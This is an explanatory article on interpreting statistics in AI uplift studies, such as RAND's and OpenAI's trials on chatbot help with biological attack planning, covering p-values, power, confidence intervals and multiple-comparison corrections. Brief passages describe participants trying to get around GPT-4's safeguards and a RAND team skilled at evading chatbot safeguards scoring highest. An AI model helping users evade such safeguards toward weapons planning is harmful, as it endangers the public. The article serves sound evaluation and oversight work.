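# Interpreting and reporting statistical results in AI uplift and dangerous-capability evaluations

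## What an uplift study measures and the statistics it uses

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI model changes what people can do. Researchers give two groups the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. Some studies concern ordinary work such as programming or law. In AI safety, the tasks stand in for steps towards serious harm, usually with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the worry is that a model might help people succeed who would otherwise have failed.

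Developers use the results when they decide what to release and with which safeguards. Anthropic's September 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists uplift trials among the evidence on whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. The other evidence includes automated tests and red teaming, in which experts probe the model for dangerous help.

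When a study finds no significant difference, it is hard to use the result to decide whether the next model is safe to release. The model may not help, or it may help and the study was too small to show it. In 2025 the organisation Active Site ran an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices, and overall success rates did not differ significantly between those with AI models and those without. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, describes how readers disagreed about the result. Some took it as proof that hands-on skill is a barrier no chatbot can get around, while others thought the models of mid-2025 were too weak.

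In a hypothetical study, 40 novices attempt a laboratory task. Twenty have only the internet, and 2 of them succeed. The other 20 have the internet and an AI model, and 6 of them succeed.

### People with the model, people without it, and the model alone

Uplift is how much access to an AI model changes what people can do, compared with the tools they already have. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects other, conflicting definitions. The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties the word to harmful tasks, and OpenAI has applied it to differences between model versions, without comparing human performance. Uplift can be zero or negative, so *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) calls "uplift study" a misnomer.

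The control arm works without the model, and uplift is measured against what people can do with the tools that arm is allowed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the published account of the Active Site trial, describes a strict version. Controls used study laptops with access to Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, while the organisers blocked AI models on both the devices and the network. The other arm had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic instead uses as its baseline the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker.

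Keeping AI out of a control arm is getting harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, points to search engines with AI built in and to participants who may use a commercial chatbot after hours. In a drug trial, by contrast, controls can rarely get the drug themselves. AI use in the control arm can raise the baseline rate (the share of that arm that succeeds) and so shrink the measured uplift, which biases a safety study toward understating the risk.

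Researchers assign participants to arms at random. If participants chose for themselves, the more motivated or skilled ones might pick the model, and their success would look like an effect of the model. Random assignment removes systematic differences of this kind, but not accidental ones. Among forty people, a few more of the skilled ones may land in one arm by chance, and the statistics below are largely used to estimate how much chance could affect the result. Random assignment also doesn't prevent problems that arise later, such as dropouts or a provider updating the model halfway through the study. And participants know whether they have a chatbot, so part of any effect may come from their expectations of it, as Paskov and colleagues note.

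Evaluators can also test a model alone, by giving it a fixed set of questions or tasks and scoring the output, with no human user involved. They can do this cheaply and repeat it for every new version of the model, whereas a new uplift study needs new participants. Samples can also be larger. The eight test suites compared in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. The 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with the people who ran them had a median of 110 participants, and the smallest had fewer than 20. But the model's score doesn't show whether a novice would think to ask the right question, notice a wrong answer, or carry out a correct one in the lab.

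*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that studies include three conditions: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Without the model-only condition, researchers can't tell whether participants contributed anything or just passed on the model's output. Anthropic's April trial came close to this design. Biologists with doctorate-level training had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Six biologists had only the internet. Twelve had Claude Mythos Preview and averaged 4.3 critical failures. Five runs of the model alone, with extra software tools, averaged 4.0. These averages give no sign that the biologists improved on what the model did without them, but five runs are too few for a reliable comparison.

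### Counting a p-value from forty people

The baseline rate in the invented study is 10%, and the success rate with the model is 30%. An effect size is any measure of how large a difference is. Two common ones are the risk difference, which is the rate with the model minus the baseline rate (20 percentage points here), and the risk ratio, which is the rate with the model divided by the baseline rate (3 here). "Risk" is a term from medicine and means only the probability of the outcome. Both measures are useful because a rise from 1% to 3% also has a risk ratio of 3, but a risk difference of only 2 percentage points.

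Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio as the main measure. When no control succeeds, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. This sign is unreliable in small studies. If the true baseline success rate is 10%, a control arm of 20 will have no successes about one time in eight.

So six people succeeded against two. How easily could luck alone do that? The null hypothesis is the assumption under test, in this case that the model makes no difference to who succeeds. If it is true, the same eight people would have succeeded in either arm, and the split of 6 to 2 came about only through the random draw. That makes the problem one of counting. There are 76,904,685 ways to place eight successful people among forty places, 20 in each arm. Six of them can fall in the model arm in 38,760 ways and the other two in the control arm in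 190 ways, and multiplying gives 7,364,400 ways to get exactly the observed split. More extreme splits count as well:

| Successes with the model | Successes without it | Ways it can happen | Share of all ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 7,364,400 | 9.6% |
| 7 | 1 | 1,550,400 | 2.0% |
| 8 | 0 | 125,970 | 0.2% |
| 6 or more | 2 or fewer | 9,040,770 | 11.8% |

The last line is the p-value, about 0.12. This procedure is Fisher's exact test, a common choice for small tables of successes and failures. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed, if there were no effect and the test's other assumptions held. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress those other assumptions, which include that the random assignment went as planned and that nobody picked this analysis out of several because of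 its result. The 0.12 is not the probability that the model is harmless, because the calculation assumes that the model has no effect.

Researchers usually compare the p-value with a significance threshold, or alpha, which they fix before they see the data. The usual threshold is 0.05, so the result here (p = 0.12) is non-significant. With two successes among the controls, the model arm would have needed eight for a significant result (p = 0.03), since seven would have given p = 0.06. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.005 for novel claims about what AI causes, which would have required eleven successes in the model arm.

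The count included only splits that favour the model, so the test is one-sided. A two-sided test also counts splits that are equally uneven in the other direction. With arms of equal size, that doubles the p-value to about 0.24. Two-sided tests are the default in most fields, but Greenland and colleagues argue that a one-sided question calls for a one-sided test. The safety question is usually one-sided, because evaluators worry that a model makes people better at causing harm, and no one would hold back a release because it made them worse. Evaluators have to choose the test before they see the data, because switching to a one-sided test afterwards can halve the p-value.

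### The range of effects that fit the data

A researcher can also test assumed effects other than zero, such as an uplift of 10 or 40 points, and check each time whether the observed counts would be surprising if that were the true effect. The 95% confidence interval contains the effects with a two-sided p-value above 0.05. For the invented study, it runs from roughly −5 to +43 points, calculated with a standard approximation that combines a separate interval for each arm. The 95% means that if researchers ran many such studies and the assumptions held, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true effect.

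This interval includes zero, which agrees with the non-significant test, but it also includes 40 points. Suppose the people responsible for the release had decided beforehand that their smallest effect of concern, the smallest uplift that would change their decision, was 15 points. "No significant difference" would be an accurate description of the result but a poor guide to their decision, because the study does not rule out an uplift of 15 points and its best single estimate, 20 points, is higher.

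### Two ways to be wrong

A test can give a significant result when there is no effect (a false alarm, or type I error) or a non-significant result when the effect is real (a miss, or type II error). Alpha limits how often false alarms happen. The chance of a miss depends on how large the true effect is and how many people take part. Researchers usually describe it through power, the probability that a study gives a significant result if the true effect has a stated size, so 80% power means a 20% chance of missing an effect of that size.

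If the model in the invented study truly raises the success rate from 10% to 30%, and researchers repeated the study many times with 20 people per arm and a one-sided Fisher test at 0.05, about 34% of the repetitions would give a significant result. The other two-thirds or so would miss a tripling of the success rate. If the model has no effect and both true rates are 10%, fewer than 1% of the repetitions would give a false alarm. That is far below the nominal 5%, because with so few successes the arms rarely differ enough to reach the threshold. This balance between missed effects and false alarms results from using a conventional alpha with a small sample, not from a deliberate choice.

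The person deciding would most like to know the probability that a particular model is dangerous, which neither error rate gives. Calculating it requires a prior probability, which is how likely the claim seemed before the data came in. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior probability. In a simple example, one claim is that all forty novices had a 20% chance of success whatever their arm, and the other is that the chances were 10% without the model and 30% with it. The observed counts are about 3.7 times as probable under the second claim, so the odds on that claim go up by a factor of 3.7. Someone who thought it 50% likely before the study would now think it 79% likely, and someone who started at 10% would end at 29%. This comparison slightly favors the claim of uplift, because its rates match the observed ones exactly. Researchers who use this approach report a credible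 interval, which contains the true effect with a stated probability given the data, the statistical model and the prior.

Both people started from a table with a p-value of 0.12, and neither ended up close to certain that the model is harmless. Even a 29% chance is high when the outcome is that a model triples the number of novices who can carry out a dangerous procedure.

How to act on a number like that depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Most research treats a false alarm as worse than a missed effect, because other people build on the false finding, while a later study can still find the missed effect. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that uplift studies should do the reverse, because overlooking a model that takes a malicious user past a catastrophic threshold does more harm than a false alarm. This seems right where the harm is mass death, because a developer can lift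 an unnecessary restriction after a better study, but no one can undo an attack.

False alarms also do harm. Anthropic writes in its September card that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and deploy chemical or biological weapons. It therefore treats Claude Mythos 5.1 "conservatively" as having that capability, and applies real-time filters and access controls. Some of the burden of these restrictions falls on legitimate biologists. A rule that counted every model as dangerous would never miss a dangerous model, but it would make the studies pointless.

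Weighing the two errors therefore requires someone to state how much uplift is too much, and developers do not always do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one company's framework for setting its danger threshold at "material uplift", to be established in controlled trials, without giving a figure for what counts as material. Without that figure, no one can tell whether a planned study has enough power, because power depends on the size of the effect the study is meant to detect.

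## Reading a p-value, and a result that is not significant

*The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) was the first position the American Statistical Association had taken on a specific point of statistical practice. It sets out six principles. A p-value can indicate how poorly the data fit a set of assumptions, which usually include that there is no effect. It does not give the probability that a hypothesis is true, it does not measure the size or importance of an effect, and on its own it is a poor measure of evidence. Researchers should disclose every analysis they ran, and no one should base a policy decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. Wasserstein and Lazar admit that none of this was new; statisticians had been repeating it for decades, with little success.

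Greenland and colleagues' guide, published as a companion to the statement, lists 25 misreadings of p-values, confidence intervals and power. Several of them can make the results of an uplift study seem more reassuring than they are.

### Not the chance that the model is harmless

The p-value of 0.12 in the invented study of forty novices is calculated only from the counts, so it is not the probability that the model does nothing. Suppose a setup mistake had made the chatbot show its users an error message for the whole study. The probability that the chatbot made no difference would then be 100%, but six successes against two could still have happened, and the p-value would still be 0.12.

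A common variant of this mistake is to read the p-value as the probability that chance produced the result. In the broken chatbot example, chance certainly produced the result, so that probability is 1, but the p-value is still 0.12. *The p-value statement, five years on* (Matthews, 2021) reports that even the US National Academies defined the p-value this way in their 2019 report on replicability in science, and later corrected the wording.

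In safety work, people can misread a p-value of 0.64 as a 64% chance that a model is harmless. The larger the p-value, the more this misreading reassures them.

### Significant but trivial, large but not significant

With enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model without human participants, scores 20,000 answers from each, and finds that 10.0% of one version's answers are dangerous and 10.7% of the other's. The p-value is about 0.02, but few people would change a release decision over a difference of 0.7 percentage points.

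One safeguard is to require a minimum effect size as well as statistical significance. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study for Amazon in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. An improvement counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale's range.

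Human studies seldom have enough participants to make trivial effects significant. More often, they miss significance even though the effect is large, and are then reported as showing no effect. Matthews describes a 2019 trial with more than 400 patients in septic shock, a life-threatening fall in blood pressure. Doctors guided treatment by either a quick physical check of the circulation or a blood test. Mortality was 8.5 percentage points lower with the physical check, but the result missed the 0.05 threshold, and the published conclusion was that the check "did not reduce" deaths. The researchers had planned for a drop of 15 points, so the trial was too small to reliably detect a drop of 8.5. They believed the check was beneficial, but the journal's referees and editor told them to temper their enthusiasm. In a later Bayesian reanalysis, the probability that the check was the better guide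 was above 90% under every prior used.

In an uplift study, evaluators with the same habit would tell a developer that a model "did not help" novices who had done better with it. Greenland and colleagues point out that a p-value above 0.05 does not mean that a study "observed" no effect, unless the two groups' results were exactly equal.

### One result significant, the other not

Suppose evaluators test a second model on another twenty novices, and eight succeed. That is significantly more than the two successes in the control arm (p = 0.03), while the first model's six successes were not (p = 0.12). There is still hardly any evidence that the two models differ, because Fisher's test comparing eight successes with six gives a one-sided p-value of 0.37. The results therefore don't justify concluding that the second model is dangerous and the first is not.

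Greenland and colleagues describe two trials with exactly the same estimated effect. One has a p-value of 0.13 and the other 0.003, only because the second estimate is twice as precise. To tell whether two effects differ, researchers have to estimate the difference and its uncertainty directly.

In the table of studies that Vaccaro and colleagues compiled, one of Anthropic's 2025 trials has people with Claude Opus 4 scoring 2.5 times as high as controls, which was significant, and people with Claude Sonnet 4 scoring 1.7 times as high, which was not. This does not show that Sonnet 4 gave no uplift, or that it gave less than Opus 4. The table has no sample sizes for this trial, so readers can't tell from it whether the difference between 2.5 and 1.7 is larger than chance would explain.

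Gupta and colleagues come close to the same error. Their model passed the test for material uplift in the radiological domain and failed it in the other three, and they conclude that uplift "is domain-dependent". That may well be true, but one pass and three failures can't establish it, especially as the chemical plans came near the threshold on one kind of measure. Establishing it would take a direct estimate of how much the uplift differs between domains.

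Several studies that are not significant individually can be significant when combined. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies, each with a non-significant p-value of 0.10, whose combined p-value is 0.01. Six of the nine entries in the table of Vaccaro and colleagues contain only non-significant results, but that count is not by itself strong evidence that models gave no uplift.

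### The case for keeping significance tests

Some statisticians want to drop the word "significant". Wasserstein and two colleagues proposed this in a 2019 editorial, and more than 800 academics signed a similar call in *Nature*, according to Matthews. They objected largely to researchers dismissing possible effects because a result is non-significant.

Mayo and Hand (2022) argue in *Statistical significance and its critics* that misuse is no reason to give up significance tests, which control how often people mistake noise for a real effect. If evaluators ran a hundred studies of models that gave no uplift, with alpha at 0.05 and the analysis fixed in advance, they could expect about five false alarms or fewer, whatever anyone believed about the models. Mayo and Hand also argue that a claim hasn't been tested if no outcome could count against it. Without a threshold, a developer who disliked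 a result could argue afterwards that it didn't count.

They also state a minimal requirement for evidence. Data support a claim only if the claim has passed a test that would probably have shown it to be false if it were. This requirement defends significance tests, but it also limits what a non-significant result can support. The study of forty novices had only about a 34% chance of detecting a tripling of the success rate, so it was a weak test of the claim that the model does not triple success.

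A task force convened by the president of the American Statistical Association sided with those who want to keep significance tests. Its *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* (2021) concluded that p-values and significance tests are important tools if people apply and interpret them properly, and that anyone who needs a threshold for a decision should set it with the consequences of a wrong decision in mind. The two sides disagree about whether to keep the tests, but they agree that a non-significant result does not by itself prove that an effect is absent.

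### How far a non-significant result should move someone

A non-significant result is still information, and how much depends on power. Suppose evaluators run 200 uplift studies. Half of the models give a real uplift, of the size the studies were designed to detect, and half give none, so the prior probability of real uplift is 50%. Alpha is 0.05, which means that 95 of the 100 models without uplift produce a non-significant result. The power decides how many of the others do:

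| Power | Real uplift, missed | No uplift, correctly non-significant | Share of non-significant results that hide real uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 95 | 70 of 165, or 42% |
| 60% | 40 | 95 | 40 of 135, or 30% |
| 90% | 10 | 95 | 10 of 105, or 10% |

At 30% power, someone who thought real uplift 50% likely should still think it 42% likely after a non-significant result. At 90% power the same words, "no significant difference", should bring that person down to about 10%. The general formula is

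P(real uplift | non-significant) = prior × (1 − power) / [prior × (1 − power) + (1 − prior) × (1 − alpha)].

The conclusion also depends on the prior. Someone who began at 80% would end at 75% after the weak study and at 30% after the strong one.

The same 200 studies show that alpha is not the chance that a significant result is false. At 30% power, there are 30 true detections and 5 false alarms, so one in seven significant results is false. If only 20 of the 200 models gave real uplift, there would be 6 true detections and 9 false alarms, so 9 of the 15 significant results would be false.

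This arithmetic is for a reader who knows only whether the result was significant. A reader with the data can do better, and may even update in the opposite direction. Someone who starts at 50% and learns only that the study of forty novices was non-significant should go down to about 40%. In the earlier comparison, the same person went up to 79% after seeing the actual counts, six against two, because those counts lean clearly towards uplift even though the difference is not significant.

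Even when a study has 90% power, a non-significant result doesn't necessarily favour "no effect", as Greenland and colleagues warn. Suppose a study has 90% power to detect an uplift of 3.24 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate), and the observed uplift is 1.7 standard errors. The two-sided p-value is 0.09 for no effect, so the result is non-significant, but it is 0.12 for the full uplift, which fits the data slightly better. If the full uplift and no effect were equally likely beforehand, a reader who knew only the power and that the result was non-significant would lower the probability of the full uplift from 50% to about 10%. A reader who also knew the observed uplift would instead raise it to about 56%. Power is useful for planning a study, but once the data are in, the estimate and its interval are more informative.

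### Twelve teams and a nine-point scale

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an early and still much-cited uplift study that illustrates these points. In 2023, RAND had teams of researchers play the role of malicious groups planning a biological attack.

The main comparison had 12 teams of three people. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios, which included a doomsday cult and a private military company. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a chatbot that Mouton and colleagues call LLM A, and one had the internet and a second chatbot, LLM B. They assigned the teams at random and did not name the models, which were ones available in summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan. No one did any laboratory work.

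Four experts in biology and four in security then marked the plans from 1 (wholly unworkable) to 9 (flawless), discussed their disagreements for two days and gave final marks. A plan's viability score is the geometric mean of its biological and operational marks, which is the square root of their product. It penalises lopsided plans: marks of 3 and 3 give a score of 3.0, while 5 and 1 give only 2.2. The twelve scores were:

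| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, which is 0.22 points below the four teams without one. Mouton and colleagues report a t-value of −0.49, which is the difference divided by its standard error, and a p-value of 0.64. They don't report a confidence interval, but the twelve scores are enough to calculate one.

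The variance, a measure of spread, is 0.34 among the four control scores and 0.99 among the eight others. Dividing each variance by its number of teams, adding the results and taking the square root gives the standard error:

√(0.34/4 + 0.99/8) ≈ 0.46 points.

Dividing −0.22 by this standard error reproduces the published t-value, apart from rounding. In a large study, a 95% interval would extend about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. With so few teams, the estimate of the spread is uncertain, so the multiplier rises to about 2.24 and the margin is about 1.0 point. The interval is therefore roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points.

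The interval depends on assumptions that twelve teams are too few to check, such as that the scores have a roughly bell-shaped distribution. Comparing teams only with others in the same scenario gives a somewhat wider interval, about −1.4 to +1.0.

The data are thus compatible with chatbots having made plans more than a point worse or 0.8 points better. The p-value of 0.64 comes from testing an uplift of zero. Testing an uplift of half a point against the same scores gives a p-value of 0.15, so Mouton and colleagues could just as correctly have reported no significant difference from an uplift of half a point.

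The interval does make large average uplift unlikely. Mayo and Hand suggest asking how often a study would have given a higher result than the observed one if the true effect were a given size. If the chatbots had truly added a full point, the result would have been higher about 99% of the time, so the scores are good evidence that the average uplift was below one point. The figure is about 93% for half a point and only 68% for no uplift, so the scores are much weaker evidence that there was no uplift.

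Pooling the two chatbots hides some of the uncertainty about each one. Developers release models one at a time, and only four teams used LLM A. Their plans scored an average of 0.12 points higher than the control group's (p = 0.87), and the same calculation gives an interval for the difference of about −1.8 to +2.0. A two-point rise would take an average plan from 3.5 to 5.5, which on the experts' scale is a move from "significant flaws" or "multiple flaws" to somewhere between "several modest flaws" and "only minor flaws". The p-value of 0.87 looks even more reassuring than 0.64, but it comes from the less informative comparison.

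Mouton and colleagues write that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point. An observed difference of that size would have been roughly at the threshold for significance. But if the true difference were 1.0, the observed difference would fall below 1.0 about half the time, so the power to detect it was only around 50%. Assuming the same spread in the scores, 80% power would have required a true difference of about 1.4 points.

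### From "no significant difference" to a "capability frontier"

The report's first key finding about the models is that planning a biological attack "currently lies beyond their capability frontier as assistive tools". The next sentence says there was no significant difference between the plans. RAND's abstract says the models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. Near the end, Mouton and colleagues write that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". This last statement is right, but it is hard to reconcile with the first.

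A comparison of averages can show that any uplift was probably below some size. Concluding from this that attack planning is "beyond the capability frontier" also requires knowing how much uplift would matter, and Mouton and colleagues set no such threshold in advance. A formal equivalence test would have required one, because it tests whether an effect lies within limits fixed beforehand. The report also treats it as settled that attack planning lies beyond the frontier, leaving open only how far beyond.

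Gupta and colleagues, summarising the study in 2026, cite the p-value of 0.64 but give neither the estimated difference nor an interval. An interval might have led to more careful reading, because the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports that people who see intervals are less likely to declare an effect present or absent.

Mouton and colleagues had other evidence, some of it better than the p-value. None of the twelve plans reached 7, the lowest satisfactory score on their scale, and the best scored 5.11. The eight plans written with a chatbot averaged 3.3, with an interval of about 2.5 to 4.1, so even at the top of that interval the average plan is far from workable. The chat logs contained nothing that gave the teams a meaningful advantage over the internet. They did contain what the report calls "unfortunate outputs", including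 a discussion of how to spread plague, but Mouton and colleagues judged that similar information was already available online. In Scenario 1, the team with LLM A said that the chatbot "just saves time".

This supports a narrower conclusion, that teams like these did not write workable plans within these time limits, with or without these chatbots. The task may have been too hard for any of the teams, or the teams may have been poor stand-ins for real attackers. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that unsuitable participants or an unrealistic design could have produced the same null result even if the models were dangerous. The main worry is also the rare workable plan rather than the average plan. A chatbot that helped one group in fifty to produce a workable plan would be alarming, and eight teams are probably too few to detect it.

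Refusals are a more serious problem with using the word "capability". LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet, but a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. The exercise tested the models with their safeguards in place, so it is a fair test of what an ordinary user could get in 2023, but not of what the models could do for someone who removed the safeguards. Mouton and colleagues say they did not test fine-tuned models or models without guardrails.

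Differences between teams make the comparison even harder to interpret. The main analysis leaves out three extra teams that worked on Scenario 3 with a chatbot. Two of them had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or chatbots, and they scored 1.25 and 2.12. The third, made up of people skilled at getting around a chatbot's safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. That score is probably too high, because only four experts marked the plan and it did not go through the discussion round, which lowered the other plans' marks by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues attributed the team's success mostly to careful reading of the scientific literature, and concluded that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

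With four control teams, a single odd one can change the result. The control team in Scenario 4 spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, and it had the lowest score of the four. Without it, the control average would be 3.70, and the chatbot teams' deficit would grow from 0.22 to 0.40 points. Including this team made the chatbots look better, but in another small study an odd team could just as easily hide a real uplift.

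Other researchers have been plainer about what a small study can do. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory (2025)* states that the study lacked the statistical power to produce significant results, and treats it mainly as a way to observe how people use AI in the lab. This gives readers observations to follow up, without a conclusion about safety that could be misquoted.

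The RAND result covers two chatbots from the summer of 2023, behind the safeguards of that time, so its p-value can't help anyone decide whether a current model is safe. In the Amazon study of 2026, experts rated the instructions from a much newer model as equal to an expert's or better in 19% of cases in biology and 69% in chemistry, though that study, too, found no material uplift in biology.

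## Testing many outcomes in one study

The RAND exercise had one main comparison, but many uplift studies measure several outcomes. Researchers may score accuracy, completeness and speed on each of several tasks, separately for novices and experts, and test every result. If the model has no effect and they run 50 independent tests at a threshold of 0.05, they will get 2.5 false alarms on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

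Outcomes in the same study are rarely independent, because someone who writes an accurate answer tends to write a complete one too. False alarms therefore come in clusters. The average number per study is still 2.5, but more studies have none and a few have many, so the chance of at least one is below 92%, though usually still far above 5%.

### The Bonferroni correction and its cost

The best-known remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides alpha by the number of tests. With 50 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.05/50 = 0.001 to count as significant. The chance of at least one false alarm is then at most the sum of the separate chances, 50 × 0.001 = 0.05, whether or not the outcomes are correlated. If they are strongly correlated, the true chance is well below 5% and the correction is stricter than it needs to be.

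Correcting for multiple tests reduces power. The table below shows the loss for a study with 25 people in each arm and one-sided tests, using a large-sample approximation. Effects are in standard deviations, which measure how much scores vary from person to person.

| Number of tests | Chance of a false alarm without correction, if independent | Bonferroni threshold | Effect detectable with 80% power | Power to detect 0.7 standard deviations |
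|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.7 | 80% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.01 | 0.9 | 56% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.005 | 1.0 | 46% |
| 50 | 92% | 0.001 | 1.1 | 27% |

An effect of 0.7 standard deviations is already large, because it means the average person with the model does better than about 76% of the controls. With an effect of 1.1 standard deviations, that share rises to about 86%. To keep 80% power to detect the smaller effect while correcting for 50 tests, researchers would need about 63 people per arm instead of 25.

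*Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for drug companies and the standard reference for drug trials, says that whether a study with many outcomes needs a correction depends on how the results will be used. If success on any one outcome would be enough to call the drug effective, the company has several chances of a false positive and must correct for them. If the drug has to succeed on every outcome, no correction is needed, because a false positive on one outcome isn't enough, but power falls. A trial with 80% power on each of two independent outcomes has only a 64% chance of detecting real effects on both, and with five outcomes the chance is 33%. A developer that called a model dangerous only if it gave significant uplift at every stage of an attack would therefore miss most real uplift.

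### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

The outcome of an early and widely reported uplift study depended on the correction for testing many outcomes. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 100 people. Fifty were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each group, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to use only the internet and 25 to use both the internet and GPT-4, its leading model at the time.

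The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students had the standard version. Some students spent a good deal of time trying to get around its safeguards. Any difference between the experts' and students' gains may therefore come from the model version as much as from expertise.

Specialists at the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Each participant did all five, in random order, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Graders scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which arm it came from. The other two metrics were time taken and self-rated difficulty. A participant who missed an early step got no accuracy points for later ones, so one mistake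 could remove most of the accuracy score.

Experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points more on accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points more than students without it. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI saw no clear effect on innovation, time or difficulty. It compared the averages with one-sided t-tests, and none of the differences was significant after a Bonferroni correction. Rank-based tests gave the same result.

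OpenAI does not state what it divided alpha by, but it describes the tests as running "across all metrics, for each task, and for each cohort", which would make 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 tests. If it divided by 50, the threshold for each test was 0.001, and a single comparison had 80% power only for effects of about 1.1 standard deviations or more. OpenAI says that with 100 participants it could detect only "very large effect sizes", and attributes the study's size to cost, time and the danger of spreading the information to more people.

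In a footnote, OpenAI says that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not adjusted for multiple comparisons, "this difference would be statistically significant". It doesn't specify whether it means the difference for the experts, the students or everyone together. It probably means the experts or the two groups combined, because the students' gain was only 0.25 points. With 25 people per arm, a gain that size is significant only if the standard deviation of the students' average scores was about half a point or less, which would be very small on a ten-point scale. The experts' gain of 0.88 points would be significant with any standard deviation up to about 1.9 points.

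Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported the footnote too broadly, writing that "the results" would have been significant without the correction. OpenAI makes that claim only for total accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues make the opposite error by leaving the footnote out of their table of uplift studies. The table gives the whole study one line, which lists people who had GPT-4 as scoring 1.15 times as high as controls, "not significant".

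OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task, since a nearly complete answer may be dangerous even if the average score barely changes. More experts reached 8 with GPT-4 than without it, but the difference was not significant on any task. It was also not significant when OpenAI added up each expert's high scores across the five tasks, although OpenAI calls the effect on that sum moderately large. Thresholds of 7 and 8 gave similar results, and too few people scored 9 or 10 for a useful comparison on any task except ideation.

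OpenAI summarized these results by saying that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. "At most" is hard to justify because the 0.88-point gain is an estimate, and the true gain could be larger or smaller.

To its credit, OpenAI warned that standard methods like its own mostly guard against false positives, while in evaluations of model risk "false negatives are potentially much more costly". It didn't mention that the company running the test also has an interest in the result. The FDA demands corrections for multiple comparisons because a drug company gains from a false positive, which lets it sell a drug that doesn't work. An AI company that tests its own model for danger gains from a false negative. A strict correction makes a positive result less likely, so it restrains the drug company but favors the AI company.

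### Marcus's objections

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, responded after Bloomberg reported that GPT-4 posed "at most" a slight risk. He argued, more convincingly on some points than others, that OpenAI had misanalysed its data, probably by accident, and that the results should leave people "more worried than comforted".

His main objection is that the study tested one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate, and a single question needs no correction. He writes that the Bonferroni correction is for fishing expeditions, in which a scientist tries many unrelated comparisons and reports the one that worked. He is right about the principle, and the FDA takes the same view of a trial with a single primary outcome if the researchers specify it in advance.

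The weak point in the argument is that OpenAI's report does not name a primary outcome. Five metrics and two groups of people give ten possible totals. If the model had no effect and the totals were independent, a researcher who could pick any significant one afterwards would have about a 40% chance of finding something to report. Accuracy was the natural choice, since OpenAI lists it first and puts it in the headline finding, so it would be unfair to suspect that OpenAI chose it for its result. But a researcher who looks only at accuracy can still choose between two groups. Correcting for those two would set the significance threshold at 0.025, and correcting for all ten totals would set it at 0.005. The footnote gives no p-value, so a reader can't tell from it whether total accuracy would pass either threshold. OpenAI published the raw data, which could settle the matter. This is the only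 one of the nine entries in Vaccaro and colleagues' table with public data.

On a cautious reading, the study gives some evidence that GPT-4 without refusals made experts more accurate, but fifty tests corrected for multiple comparisons were a poor way to look for that effect. Marcus goes further and writes that the result "should be viewed as significant".

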